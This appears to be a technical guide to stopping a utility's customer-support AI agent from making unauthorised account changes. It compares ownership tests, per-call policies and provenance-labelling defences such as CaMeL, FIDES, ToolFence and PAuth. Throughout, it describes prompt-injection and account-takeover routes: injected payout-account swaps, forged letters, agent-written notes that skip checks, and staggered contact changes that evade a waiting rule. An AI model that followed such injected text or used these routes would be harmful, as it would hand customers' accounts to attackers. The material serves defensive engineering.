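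The daughter's permission doesn't let her change her father's email address or phone number. A carer who can replace the recovery address can lock the owner out, and family members sometimes steal from each other. If the daughter wants to receive her father's bills, the company can add her address as a second contact without replacing his. He should be able to see and withdraw her permission. If he no longer has the capacity to manage his affairs, an employee needs to examine the legal documents, because a chat agent can't verify a power of attorney from a description of it.

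### A two-account test

Two test customers, A and B, are enough to reveal a missing ownership check:

1. Log in as A and change A's email address. This has to succeed, because a broken tool would pass every later step.
2. Still logged in as A, ask the agent to change B's email address, and give it B's customer number.
3. Skip the model and send the same call directly to the tool, using A's login and B's number.
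4. Look in the database to see whether either record changed.

The third step matters most. In the second, the model may refuse politely and hide the fact that no check exists behind it. An automated version of the third and fourth steps could be:

```
def test_a_cannot_change_b():
    before = [read_record(A), read_record(B)]
    call_tool("change_email",
              {"customer_id": B.id, "new_email": "test@example.com"},
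              login=A.login)
    assert [read_record(A), read_record(B)] == before
```

The test looks at A's record too, because a tool that ignores the unexpected customer ID might put the new address on A's account.

The company should run the test on every tool that reads or changes a record, including those that send mail, and repeat it without a login and with a carer's expired permission. In a similar test, the company can try to change a forbidden field in A's own record. Semgrep advises companies to block any release that fails authorisation tests.

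### An attack inside the owner's own session

Checking a user's session and delegated token doesn't help when she asks the agent to take her new address from an email and it uses a stranger's email instead. The session and token are both genuine, so the change goes through.

Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. They argue that authorisation decisions must consider both who delegated the authority and where the content behind the action came from. The utility's checks establish that Dana is authorised to make the call, but not who wrote the address.

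## Checking each call against a fixed policy

The utility's session and tokens determine whose record the agent can change, but not whether a change should go ahead. Suppose someone steals Dana's password, logs in as her and asks the agent to change her email address and then her phone number. The session is valid, the agent has the tools for both changes, and both new values pass the format checks. A rule against changing both details in the same week would stop the second change, but code has to enforce it when the call arrives.

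That is the job of per-call authorisation, which, unlike capability gating, looks at the actual values in every call before it takes effect.

### What three frameworks check by default

Many companies build agents with a framework, a code library that passes messages to the model and runs its tool calls. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited three of them: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. He read the public source code to find out whether fixed code checks the argument values after the model produces a call, and refuses the call if the check fails. He recorded the exact versions so that others could repeat the audit.

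All three frameworks let a company choose which tools the agent has. None of them checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised:

- **LangChain and LangGraph** find the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it.
- **LlamaIndex** checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, it receives an error message, but the framework doesn't treat this as a security event.
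- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit** has a list of permitted actions and uses an API key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

To show what the defaults allow, Mellafe Zuvic scripted a call that a manipulated model might produce, which replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system, and the account changed. A similar demonstration worked with LlamaIndex. Mellafe Zuvic attacked no live service and reported no specific vulnerability. He also didn't examine Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

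A framework's developers can't know who may change which account at the utility, so the company has to supply that rule itself.

### Adding a check to a framework

LangChain has an optional component that pauses a tool call until a person approves, edits or rejects it. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers, explains that a company can attach a condition to each tool, so only calls with certain argument values pause. AI Pulse (2026) was already describing this feature on 3 June, so it isn't a response to the audit. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the component automatically approves calls to any tool that the company hasn't listed.

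LangChain evaluates the condition again when the agent resumes after a pause. If the condition no longer applies, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. This can happen with rules that depend on time. Suppose the utility pauses any phone number change within seven days of an email change. An employee rejects a suspicious phone number change on the seventh day, the agent resumes on the eighth, and the change goes through. The company should evaluate such a rule once and store the result.

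Newer features don't fill the gap either. LangChain 1.5 adds "decision models", but their answers are probabilistic, so they can't serve as a fixed rule. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes permissions that a company can set separately for each live account or test environment, which is still capability gating. For individual calls, Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* shows developers how to write their own code to pause a refund for human approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes framework defaults as lagging behind research, though it appears to rely on the same audit.

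Several frameworks also offer hooks, where a company can insert its own code. A blocking hook runs before the tool call and holds the call until it gets an answer. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists such hooks in Claude Code, Cursor, CrewAI and other products, and proposes a common format for the policies they apply. If the policy service is unavailable, the hook refuses the call. In the paper's tests, a decision took a median of 53 milliseconds, which a customer in a chat wouldn't notice.

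Uchibeke's list includes a LangChain callback, but Mellafe Zuvic found that a callback can't block a call through its return value. Both could be right if the callback blocks the call by raising an error. A company that uses such a callback should check that a refused call leaves the database unchanged.

Uchibeke, whose company developed the format, also offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into unauthorised actions. Participants succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. A policy that refused every call would also have blocked every attempt, so this result is informative only if we also know how many legitimate calls the restrictive policy refused.

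### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic built his own check, ScopeGate, which runs between the model and the tools and involves no language model. A simplified policy for the payout tool could look like this:

```
"update_payout_account": {
  "allowed_args": { "account": ["acct_MERCHANT_001"] },
  "needs_idempotency": true
}
```

Suppose injected text leads the model to propose `acct_ATTACKER_999`. ScopeGate applies five stages in order:

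1. **Scope.** The policy has to list the tool. It lists `update_payout_account`, so the call continues. ScopeGate would refuse an unlisted tool or a misspelt name here.
2. **Allowed values.** Each restricted argument has to match an entry on its list. The attacker's account isn't there, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling.** For a tool that moves money, such as one that issues refunds, the amount has to be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
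4. **Protection against repeats.** Some calls need an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The key has to come from trusted code, and ScopeGate refuses the call if it is missing.
5. **Default denial.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every stage. An error during the check also leads to a refusal.

Even an attacker who controls every word the model reads can change only the proposed account, not the list that ScopeGate checks it against.

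### What the ScopeGate tests cover

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 fixed attacks, including account names with invisible characters or lookalike letters, and arguments of the wrong type. ScopeGate allowed none of them. Spelling tricks are unlikely to work against a list that requires exact matches, because an altered name won't be on it.

He then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and gave the model the reason for each refusal. GLM-5.2 made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced legitimate ones, which went through. In a separate test, ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls.

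The fixed attacks did expose a bug in an earlier prototype. Programming languages have a special value called NaN, for "not a number", which represents the result of an undefined calculation. Any comparison of size with NaN is false, so the order in which a programmer writes the check matters:

```
if amount > ceiling: refuse                  # NaN gets through
if not (0 <= amount <= ceiling): refuse      # NaN is refused
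```

The prototype rejected only amounts greater than the ceiling, so an amount of NaN passed. The corrected version requires the amount to be finite and within the allowed range. Contact fields are also safer with a rule that describes acceptable values, because it will usually reject a value its author never thought of, which a rule that describes bad values would let through.

Mellafe Zuvic ran these small tests on his own software. A check that wrongly refused a quarter of all legitimate calls would still have about a 6% chance of accepting ten out of ten. He describes the attack results as limited to the attacks he wrote and the one attacking model he used. More narrowly, the demonstration does show that a few lines of policy can stop the call LangChain ran by default. Such a check matters most for the low-cost models, which did worse on average in his 27-model comparison.

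### Progent's rules over arguments

ScopeGate compares values with a list. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a more flexible system whose rules can also use patterns, numerical limits and combinations of conditions. For the utility's email tool, two simplified rules might be:

```
forbid change_email when new_email matches "@utility\.example$"
allow  change_email when new_email matches ".+@.+"
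```

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, so the agent can't put one of the company's own addresses on a customer's account. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. It can then end the session, ask the user what to do, or send the model an explanation so the model can continue with the rest of the task. A company can also write fixed rules that take priority over those for a particular task.

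In tests on AgentDojo, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second test, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents still completed their users' tasks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that attacks arrive only in outside material. The AgentDojo improvement therefore doesn't apply directly to a support desk, where the user may be the attacker, like the man who asks for someone else's account.

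### Why no rule may come from the model

Progent normally has a language model write the rules for each task from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. A separate program, called a solver, compares the old and new rules. A revision takes effect automatically unless it allows additional calls, in which case it requires approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of revisions needed approval.

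When the user is honest, having a model write rules from the user's request is a reasonable way to avoid writing rules for every possible task. At a support desk, however, the request may come from an attacker. If he asks the agent to change a customer's email address to his own, the model will write a rule that allows exactly that address. The solver won't block that rule, because it checks only whether later revisions widen the original rules.

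Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of a policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, because the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule meant to stop it. The ban includes rules that a model drafted before the conversation began, and the policy must not change during the conversation.

It is easy to miss that an agent can affect a policy's decisions by writing data the policy reads. Suppose a support agent can write account notes, and the policy skips a check when a note reads "identity confirmed". An attacker who gets the agent to write that note can avoid the check without changing the policy. For this reason, *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents that disclose private data, treats any claim of authority inside a tool call's arguments as untrusted. An argument such as `verified: true` should have no effect on the decision. *Agenra* (2026), which presents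 a language for writing agent policies, also bars the agent from issuing approvals or adding values to the trusted lists.

The rules also shouldn't be stored only in the prompt. Long-running agents periodically replace older messages with a summary to save space, and Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the summaries preserved on average only 17% of the user's constraints. They also recommend storing approvals outside the prompt, with a count of how often the agent has used each one. Without that count, an agent that restarts after a crash can carry out an approved action a second time.

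Some of the facts a policy uses, such as when the email address was last updated, change during a conversation. Ordinary code can read these facts from the company's database on each call while the rules stay fixed.

### A new address is never on the list

The payout example works because the merchant's real account is already on file. If the merchant opens a new bank account, an employee can verify it and add it to the list through a separate process, so the agent never needs permission to add accounts.

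Unlike the call in the payout example, the agent's call to change Dana's email address is itself the process for adding a new value. A policy that allowed only addresses on a list of her known ones would refuse every real change, because the new address isn't on the list yet. If the agent could first add the new address to the list, the policy would accept every change, including an attacker's.

For contact fields, the policy therefore needs a third outcome besides "allow" and "deny", which is "needs confirmation". Several recent designs include one. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents in which the decision to allow, prompt or deny depends on the tool, its arguments, the current state and the active policy. Uchibeke's format can also refer a call to a person, but his published software doesn't implement this yet.

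*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how to hold a call. The policy software stores the call without sending anything to the database and tells the agent only that it is pending. A decision has to arrive through a channel that the agent can't read or forge, and if none arrives in time, the software refuses the call. The confirmation has to apply to the exact call on hold, so that nobody can change the address after Dana approves the call.

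### A policy for the utility

Since the new value itself reveals so little, the policy has to rely on the circumstances: how the customer logged in, which field the call would change, and what else has changed recently. The utility's policy could look like this:

```
def decide(call, session, history):
    if call.tool not in ["change_billing_date",
                         "change_email", "change_phone"]:
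        return "deny"
    if not session.logged_in or not valid_format(call):
        return "deny"
    if call.tool == "change_billing_date":
        return "allow"
    if not session.is_record_owner:
        return "deny"
    if (history.other_contact_changed(call.tool, days=7)
            and not session.older_second_factor):
        return "deny"
    return "needs confirmation"
```

The runtime treats an error in this function as a denial. It runs the function only after the code from the previous section has identified the record and checked any permission to act for its owner.

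`other_contact_changed` is true if the call would change the email address within seven days of a phone change, or the phone number within seven days of an email change. `older_second_factor` is true if the customer has also used a second proof of identity, such as an authenticator app, and set it up before the earlier change. The second proof must be older than that change because an attacker who has just replaced Dana's phone number would receive any code sent to it.

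The function gives these answers:

| Request | Login | Other contact detail changed this week? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana moves her billing date | Password | Yes | Allow |
| Dana gives a new email address | Password | No | Needs confirmation |
| Dana gives a new phone number two days later | Password | Yes | Deny |
| Dana makes the same request with an authenticator app she set up last year | Password and app | Yes | Needs confirmation |
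| A daughter changes her father's email address | Her own login, acting for him | No | Deny |
| A visitor gives a new email address for account 40117 | None | No | Deny |

The policy never returns "allow" for a new email address or phone number, however strong the login. A strong login is good evidence that the caller is Dana, but it doesn't show that the new address or number is hers.

A model can produce both contact changes in one response. If the runtime handles them at once, neither check will find a recent change, and both calls will pass. Millstone and colleagues therefore require decisions that depend on history to run one at a time for each record. A change awaiting confirmation also has to count as recent, or an attacker could start both changes and confirm them together.

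### Customers the policy refuses by mistake

The seven-day rule will mostly inconvenience people who change internet and phone providers together. They have a good reason to update both details on the same day, and many won't have an authenticator app. The agent should explain that an employee can make the second change after checking the customer's identity.

If 1,000 of the utility's 20,000 monthly contact changes fall into this group and each takes an employee ten minutes, the work would take about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job. A one-day waiting period would reduce the work but give Dana less time to notice a warning sent to her old phone number.

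If Dana mistypes her new email address, she can request another email change straight away to correct it, because the rule considers only the other contact detail. But she might be refused if she tried to change her phone number first and that change failed because of a database fault. *Agenra* counts an attempt against its limit even when the result is unknown. That is safer, but the utility should remove the attempt from the history once it confirms that nothing changed.

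Millstone and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with agents working on simulated office systems. Their controls reduced the share of trials with a data leak or forbidden change from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of requests the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. When they counted only useful work completed without a leak or forbidden change, the agents did about 22 percentage points better with the controls. Most of the controls they tested limit what an agent can read. They didn't test the write controls or the long-lasting approvals in their company's commercial product, so the results give only a rough idea of how a contact policy would perform.

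### Keeping the rules up to date

A policy can enforce only the rules that someone has written. *Agenra* states this limit, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, which are hard to write by hand. For example, the utility's policy has no rule about password resets, so someone who has just reset Dana's password through a stolen mailbox can still reach "needs confirmation" for a new phone number.

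Default denial makes some omissions obvious, because a new tool won't work until someone writes a rule for it. But a programmer in a hurry may write a rule that allows every call to the tool, and nothing will seem wrong. Millstone and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting the policy in two. The people responsible for the data decide the most that any agent may do, and the team that builds an agent can only restrict it further. At the utility, the customer records team could require confirmation for every new email address, and the support team couldn't remove that requirement.

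Written instructions also need code that enforces them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that developers give to agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no such control. The company can keep a set of test calls, such as the six in the table, and run them whenever someone changes the policy or adds a tool. It should also review real refusals every month, because employees will be tempted to bypass a rule that mostly stops honest customers.

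### Attacks the policy misses

An attacker who knows about the seven-day rule can change Dana's phone number on the first day and her email address on the ninth. By then the first change is more than seven days old, and any confirmation code sent to the phone number on file goes to him. The waiting period helps only if Dana learns of the first change and objects. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation, name limits on the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved problems.

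The policy check also has no record of where the address in a call came from, so it returns "needs confirmation" whether the agent took the address from Dana's email or from a stranger's.

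## Checking where a value came from

A provenance check accepts a sensitive argument only if its value came from a source allowed to supply it, so it can treat a message from Dana differently from a stranger's.

Fixed limits can't check where a value came from, because they apply to every request alike. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that caps an agent's payments at $500. If a user asks the agent to pay $100, it isn't entitled to pay $499, even though that is under the cap. Permission to read a source also doesn't make everything in it trustworthy. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox the agent is allowed to read can also contain an attacker's instructions.

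Suppose Dana logs in to her utility account and writes, "Please use the new phone number in my latest letter." The utility scans incoming letters and files each one under the customer's account. Dana's letter gives her new number as (202) 555-0175. The support inbox also contains a message from a stranger posing as Dana, which gives the number as (202) 555-0199. Dana's request authorizes the agent to take the number from her letter, but not from the inbox.

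### How labels work

A provenance label is a note that the runtime attaches to a value and the model can't edit. The technique comes from information-flow control, an older field of computer security that tracks data as it moves through a program. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret.

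Labels can also be more specific. In the scheme that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) set out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, an integrity label can list everyone who could have written a value, and a confidentiality label everyone who may read it. When a program combines two values, it combines their labels too:

```
writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)
readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
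```

The symbol ∪ means everyone in either set. If Dana wrote half of a note and a stranger wrote the other half, either of them could have influenced the whole. Only people who may read both halves may read the whole note.

A tool's result takes on the labels of the arguments, of the model output that requested the call and of the data the tool read. For Dana's request, the labels would build up like this:

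| Step | Value | Who could have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana types her request | The request | Dana |
| `latest_letter` returns the scan | The letter's text | Dana, the letter's writer |
| A model picks out the number | (202) 555-0175 | Dana, the letter's writer |
| The agent calls `change_phone` | The whole call | Dana, the letter's writer |

The table lists the letter's writer separately because the utility hasn't established that Dana wrote the letter.

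Checking becomes difficult if the agent also opens the stranger's message. The runtime can't tell exactly which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the safe course is to give the output the labels of everything the model has read. The number may still come from Dana's letter, but its label now includes the stranger, and a strict check refuses it. Costa and colleagues found that an ordinary agent that kept everything in one conversation completed 93.3% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks without such checks and 20% with them.

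Labels also have to stay with a value when it is copied. Suppose the agent saves the stranger's number in an account note and reads the note a few steps later. The number now seems to come from the utility's own records. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* addresses this with a rule that a value that first arrived as part of an instruction in outside text keeps that origin however often it reappears. However, the paper's system clears its labels when the task ends. If another employee's agent might read the note after that, the utility has to store the label in the database with the note.

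### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids the mixing problem by dividing the work between two models. One plans and never reads untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text and has no tools. For Dana's request, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The planning model receives her request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and permitted readers.
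3. When the program needs something from the letter, the interpreter gives the letter to the second, quarantined model and takes back only the answer.
4. Before `change_phone` runs, the interpreter compares the number's label with the utility's policy.

The program might be:

```
letter = latest_letter()
number = ask_quarantined_model("What is the new phone number?", letter)
change_phone(number)
```

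This program never opens the support inbox, so the stranger's number can't reach `change_phone`. It also has no line that changes the email address, so it wouldn't carry out an instruction in the letter to do so. The letter's text can still influence which number the quarantined model returns.

Li and colleagues, who developed a competing defense called ToolFence, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with four models, and no attack succeeded. But with Qwen3-max and no attack, CaMeL completed 43.1% of tasks, compared with 66.3% for the undefended agent. It also took 12.95 times as long, because it calls the model repeatedly to write and run its programs. CaMeL's own developers might have set it up better. Li and colleagues used the same model for both of CaMeL's roles, so the results depend heavily on how well that model writes the restricted programs CaMeL uses.

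### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also uses a quarantined model, but its planner can decide on each step as it goes along. The runtime hides untrusted text from the planner instead of requiring a complete program in advance:

1. The runtime labels Dana's message as trusted, and the agent calls `latest_letter`.
2. The letter is untrusted, so the runtime stores its text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Results that are as trusted as the conversation stay visible.
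3. The planner asks the quarantined model to find the new number in that variable. The answer goes into a second variable, which is also untrusted.
4. The planner calls `change_phone` with the second variable. The runtime fills in the number and checks the labels on the call and on the number.

The decision to call `change_phone` is trusted, because it followed from Dana's request alone, but the number isn't. Whether the call goes through depends on the utility's policy. For an agent that sends messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message. A phone number that will receive login codes is more like a recipient. A policy that requires a trusted number would block both the one in Dana's letter and the stranger's, unless the utility decided to trust letters filed under her account.

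The confidentiality labels control where information may go. If the agent tried to send Dana's bill to someone who isn't on the bill's list of readers, the runtime would block it.

FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a short list. A policy may then accept an answer drawn from untrusted text, since a single yes or no can hardly carry an attacker's instructions. This would help if the agent only had to find out whether Dana's letter mentions a new number. It doesn't help with the number itself, because the attacker only needs to supply the wrong ten digits, even though they can't contain an instruction.

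Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using attack text written with knowledge of the agent's tools. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never against FIDES with the checks on. The checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so FIDES's main benefit is completing more tasks under the same checks. Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES with checks completed 50%. FIDES's lead with checks on roughly doubled when the agents used o1, a reasoning model.

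These are Microsoft's own results, and the way the fields were labelled improved them. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it has to decide whether an attacker could write to each field.

Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the planner has read the file, the conversation is no longer trusted, so the checks block later steps such as updating the user's personal details. Dana's request resembles these tasks, and a company that enforces strict labels should expect to refuse some requests like hers.

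Labels also can't show whether a decision was sensible. In one banking task, the user wanted the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were untrusted. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description, which broke no rule.

### ToolFence

ToolFence lets the agent read everything and controls what it can do afterwards. Before the agent starts, a separate model compiles the user's request into a list of permissions. This compiler sees only the request and the company's own tool descriptions, so text in a letter or email can't influence it. Each permission specifies a tool, a number of uses and one of three rules for each argument:

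- **Fixed:** the argument must equal a value from the request or from a trusted company record.
- **Derived:** the value must appear in the output of a named tool during this session.
- **Free:** the agent may choose the value, because the argument isn't sensitive.

If Dana had typed her new number, the permission would fix it. Since she referred to her letter, the permission would look like this:

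```
tool:       change_phone
new_phone:  derived from latest_letter
uses:       1
```

Ordinary code then compares each call with the permission:

| Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|
| `change_phone("+12025550199")`, from the stranger's message | Refused: the number isn't in the output of `latest_letter` |
| `change_phone("+12025550175")`, from Dana's letter | Allowed |
| The second call again | Refused: no uses left |

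The letter has (202) 555-0175 and the call has +12025550175, so the code has to convert both numbers to the same format before comparing them. A derived rule can also be too permissive. Any number in Dana's letter would pass, including her old number or her sister's if the letter mentions them.

The compiler sometimes leaves out a step that the task needs. A reviewing model can then grant a new permission. It receives the request and the kind of source each argument would have, but not the proposed values. It is instructed to refuse if a sensitive value would come from the agent itself. If it grants the permission, the agent has to propose the call again, and the code still checks the actual values.

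Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with eleven other defences. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-max. The times are averages over 200 AgentDojo runs. PromptArmor is a filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded, AgentLAB | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
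| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 76.3% | 6.3 s |
| PromptArmor | 0.8% | 63.2% | 60.3% | 9.5 s |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% | 35.2% | 81.7 s |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% | 29.4% | 10.3 s |

ToolFence stopped every AgentDojo attack. Compared with the undefended agent, its task completion rate was only 2.0 percentage points lower, but it took 1.63 times as long. A simple filter comes close to the same result on AgentDojo, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best defences. AgentLAB is much harder because it spreads its attacks over several records. Li and colleagues found that such attacks can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, so the reviewing model sometimes approves permissions that are too broad.

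Li and colleagues also tested the effect of the argument rules more directly, by removing them and leaving everything else in place. On ASB, with Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%, while the share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed. Without the reviewing model, attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed 35.8% of tasks instead of 44.3%.

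### PAuth

PAuth, the design in *Beyond OAuth*, is for tasks that involve several services that don't trust the agent. In Sharma and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it.
2. Each bank's own model translates the request into a simple program, and ordinary code works out which calls that bank should expect.
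3. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the function that produced the figure.
4. Chase verifies the signature, checks that $1,200 is more than $1,000, divides by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi.

If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user for approval. The agent can't alter the balance without invalidating Citi's signature.

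Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from what the user had asked. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. With the original wording of the requests, 71 tasks ran without further questions and 29 needed the user's approval. After the researchers rewrote the requests to spell out every value, all 100 ran without further questions.

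Dana's request would need her approval. The records service can't check the number by repeating the model's reading of the letter, as Chase can repeat a division, because the model might give a different answer. PAuth therefore represents the number with a placeholder that no value can match, so the service asks Dana. Alternatively, the agent can read the letter first, rewrite her request with (202) 555-0175 highlighted and have her sign the new version. If Dana had used an online form with a separate field for the new number, the form service could have signed that field and no model would have needed to read it.

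### Intent graphs

Shavit (2026), of the security company Silverfort, describes a lighter check in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a plan, called an intent graph, that lists the tools the task needs, any values the request determines and sometimes the order of the steps. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan in a few millionths of a second.

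The plan doesn't restrict values that the agent has to look up. Dana's request doesn't contain her new number, so the plan would allow `change_phone` with any number, including the stranger's. An intent graph can stop an extra call to `change_email`, but in this case it can't stop within-tool hijacking.

Shavit applied the check to recorded AgentDojo runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Attack success fell from 45.7% to 3.3%, but the check also flagged 40% of legitimate tasks. A more lenient version let the agent read the user's own data freely and ignored the order of steps. With this version, 4.3% of attacks succeeded and 27.6% of legitimate tasks were flagged. Having a reasoning model review the flagged calls reduced the share of legitimate tasks flagged to 21.1%. A much simpler defence, in which a model removes unneeded tools before the task starts, let 6.5% of attacks succeed without reducing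 the number of legitimate tasks completed. In a small live trial with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without the check, so these recordings don't show how much protection the check would add today.

### The letter in all five designs

Suppose an attacker mails the utility a forged letter in Dana's name, or a thief who has her password types his own number into the chat. The table shows what each design does in these cases.

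| Design | Dana's letter | Stranger's message | Forged letter | Thief types a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, if the policy allows letters | Accepted | Never reaches the call | Accepted | Accepted |
| FIDES, if letters are untrusted | Refused | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| FIDES, if letters are trusted | Accepted | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| ToolFence | Accepted | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
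| PAuth | User has to approve | User has to approve | User has to approve | Accepted |
| Intent graph | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The FIDES rows assume a policy that requires a trusted phone number.

To forge the letter, the attacker needs Dana's name and customer number, which are both on an old bill. The utility's mailroom scans his letter and files it under account 40117. If it arrives after Dana's, it becomes her latest letter. When she asks the agent to use the number in her latest letter, the agent reads the attacker's letter, and ToolFence accepts his number because it appears in the output of `latest_letter`. The label and the check are both correct, but the utility had already made a mistake by filing the letter under Dana's name without verifying who sent it.

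This attack depends on Dana making that request at the right time, so it would rarely work against a chosen victim. An attacker who posted a thousand letters might do better. Email gives the utility slightly more evidence of who sent a message. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address with DMARC, a standard for detecting forged senders. DMARC doesn't help if the attacker has broken into Dana's mailbox.

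### When the model misreads the request

ToolFence, PAuth and intent graphs all rely on a model to translate the user's words into rules. Sharma and colleagues argue that mistakes at this stage are mostly harmless. PAuth refuses anything its rules don't allow, so a wrong rule usually leads to an extra question. An attack would get through only if the wrong rule matched the attacker's account number or amount by chance. The researchers tested four models, three of them on only some of the tasks, and found no translation errors. But most of the requests were unambiguous, and the researchers had rewritten the vague ones.

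The argument is convincing for values but weaker for sources. If ToolFence's compiler interpreted "my latest letter" as "the latest message about my account", the stranger's message would qualify, and the rule would accept whatever number it contained. The same would happen if the tool description didn't mark `new_phone` as sensitive and the compiler left it unconstrained.

A support desk can avoid this risk by writing the source rules itself, which also meets Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that no rule come from a model. The utility's rules could be:

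```
allowed_sources = {
  "new_email":    ["typed by the customer in this session"],
  "new_phone":    ["typed by the customer in this session"],
  "billing_date": ["typed by the customer in this session",
                   "letter on file"]
}
```

Under these rules, the agent would tell Dana that it can't take a phone number from a letter, and would ask her to type the number instead. Typing ten digits is a small inconvenience, and it removes the need for a quarantined model, signed envelopes or a compiler.

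### Matching what the customer typed

To apply the rule, the runtime collects the email addresses and phone numbers in Dana's own messages and checks that the address or number in the call is among them. It has to compare whole addresses. If Dana wrote `dana.new@example.com`, a search for matching text would also accept `new@example.com`, which could be someone else's mailbox.

This check catches some errors that the format checks miss, such as a dropped letter or a switch from `example.com` to `example.net`, because the altered address isn't one Dana typed. It doesn't catch her own typing mistakes. If she types both her old and new addresses, the agent could still choose the wrong one. On a phone call, the text comes from speech recognition, which may have transcribed a digit incorrectly.

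Customers also paste in text that other people wrote. If Dana copies the stranger's message into the chat and asks the agent to deal with it, the check treats the stranger's number as if she had supplied it. Li and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when testing how precisely ToolFence's permissions worked. ToolFence wrongly accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised calls, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. They describe this as an inherent limitation of checking where values come from.

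### When the impostor is the caller

The thief with Dana's password is harder to stop, because every design treats the user's request as the source of authority. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are trusted, and Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the request. Neither assumption accounts for a thief who writes the request himself. When he types his own number, the runtime correctly labels it as coming from the user and the call passes, even though the label shows only that someone typed the number in Dana's session.

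A provenance check would also have accepted the email addresses in the Instagram takeovers, because the attackers typed them into the chat themselves. AgentDojo's users are honest, so the low attack rates on it don't cover this case.

Shavit tested whether an intent graph could help detect an impostor. He combined AgentDojo runs into longer simulated sessions, and in some of them a second person took over partway through. The audit scored each call on how well it fitted the plan, but the scores contained no information about the takeover. This makes sense because each new request produces a new plan, and the impostor's calls fit the impostor's requests. The audit did much better when injected text caused the unwanted calls. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected 76% of those cases, compared with 7% to 12% for detectors of unusual behaviour.

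Asking the user to approve the change doesn't solve the problem if the question appears in the same session. If the thief's request were vague enough for PAuth to require approval, he would give it himself.

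## Confirming, announcing and undoing a change

The utility's policy holds every new email address or phone number for confirmation. This helps only if an attacker can't supply the confirmation himself.

### Three kinds of confirmation

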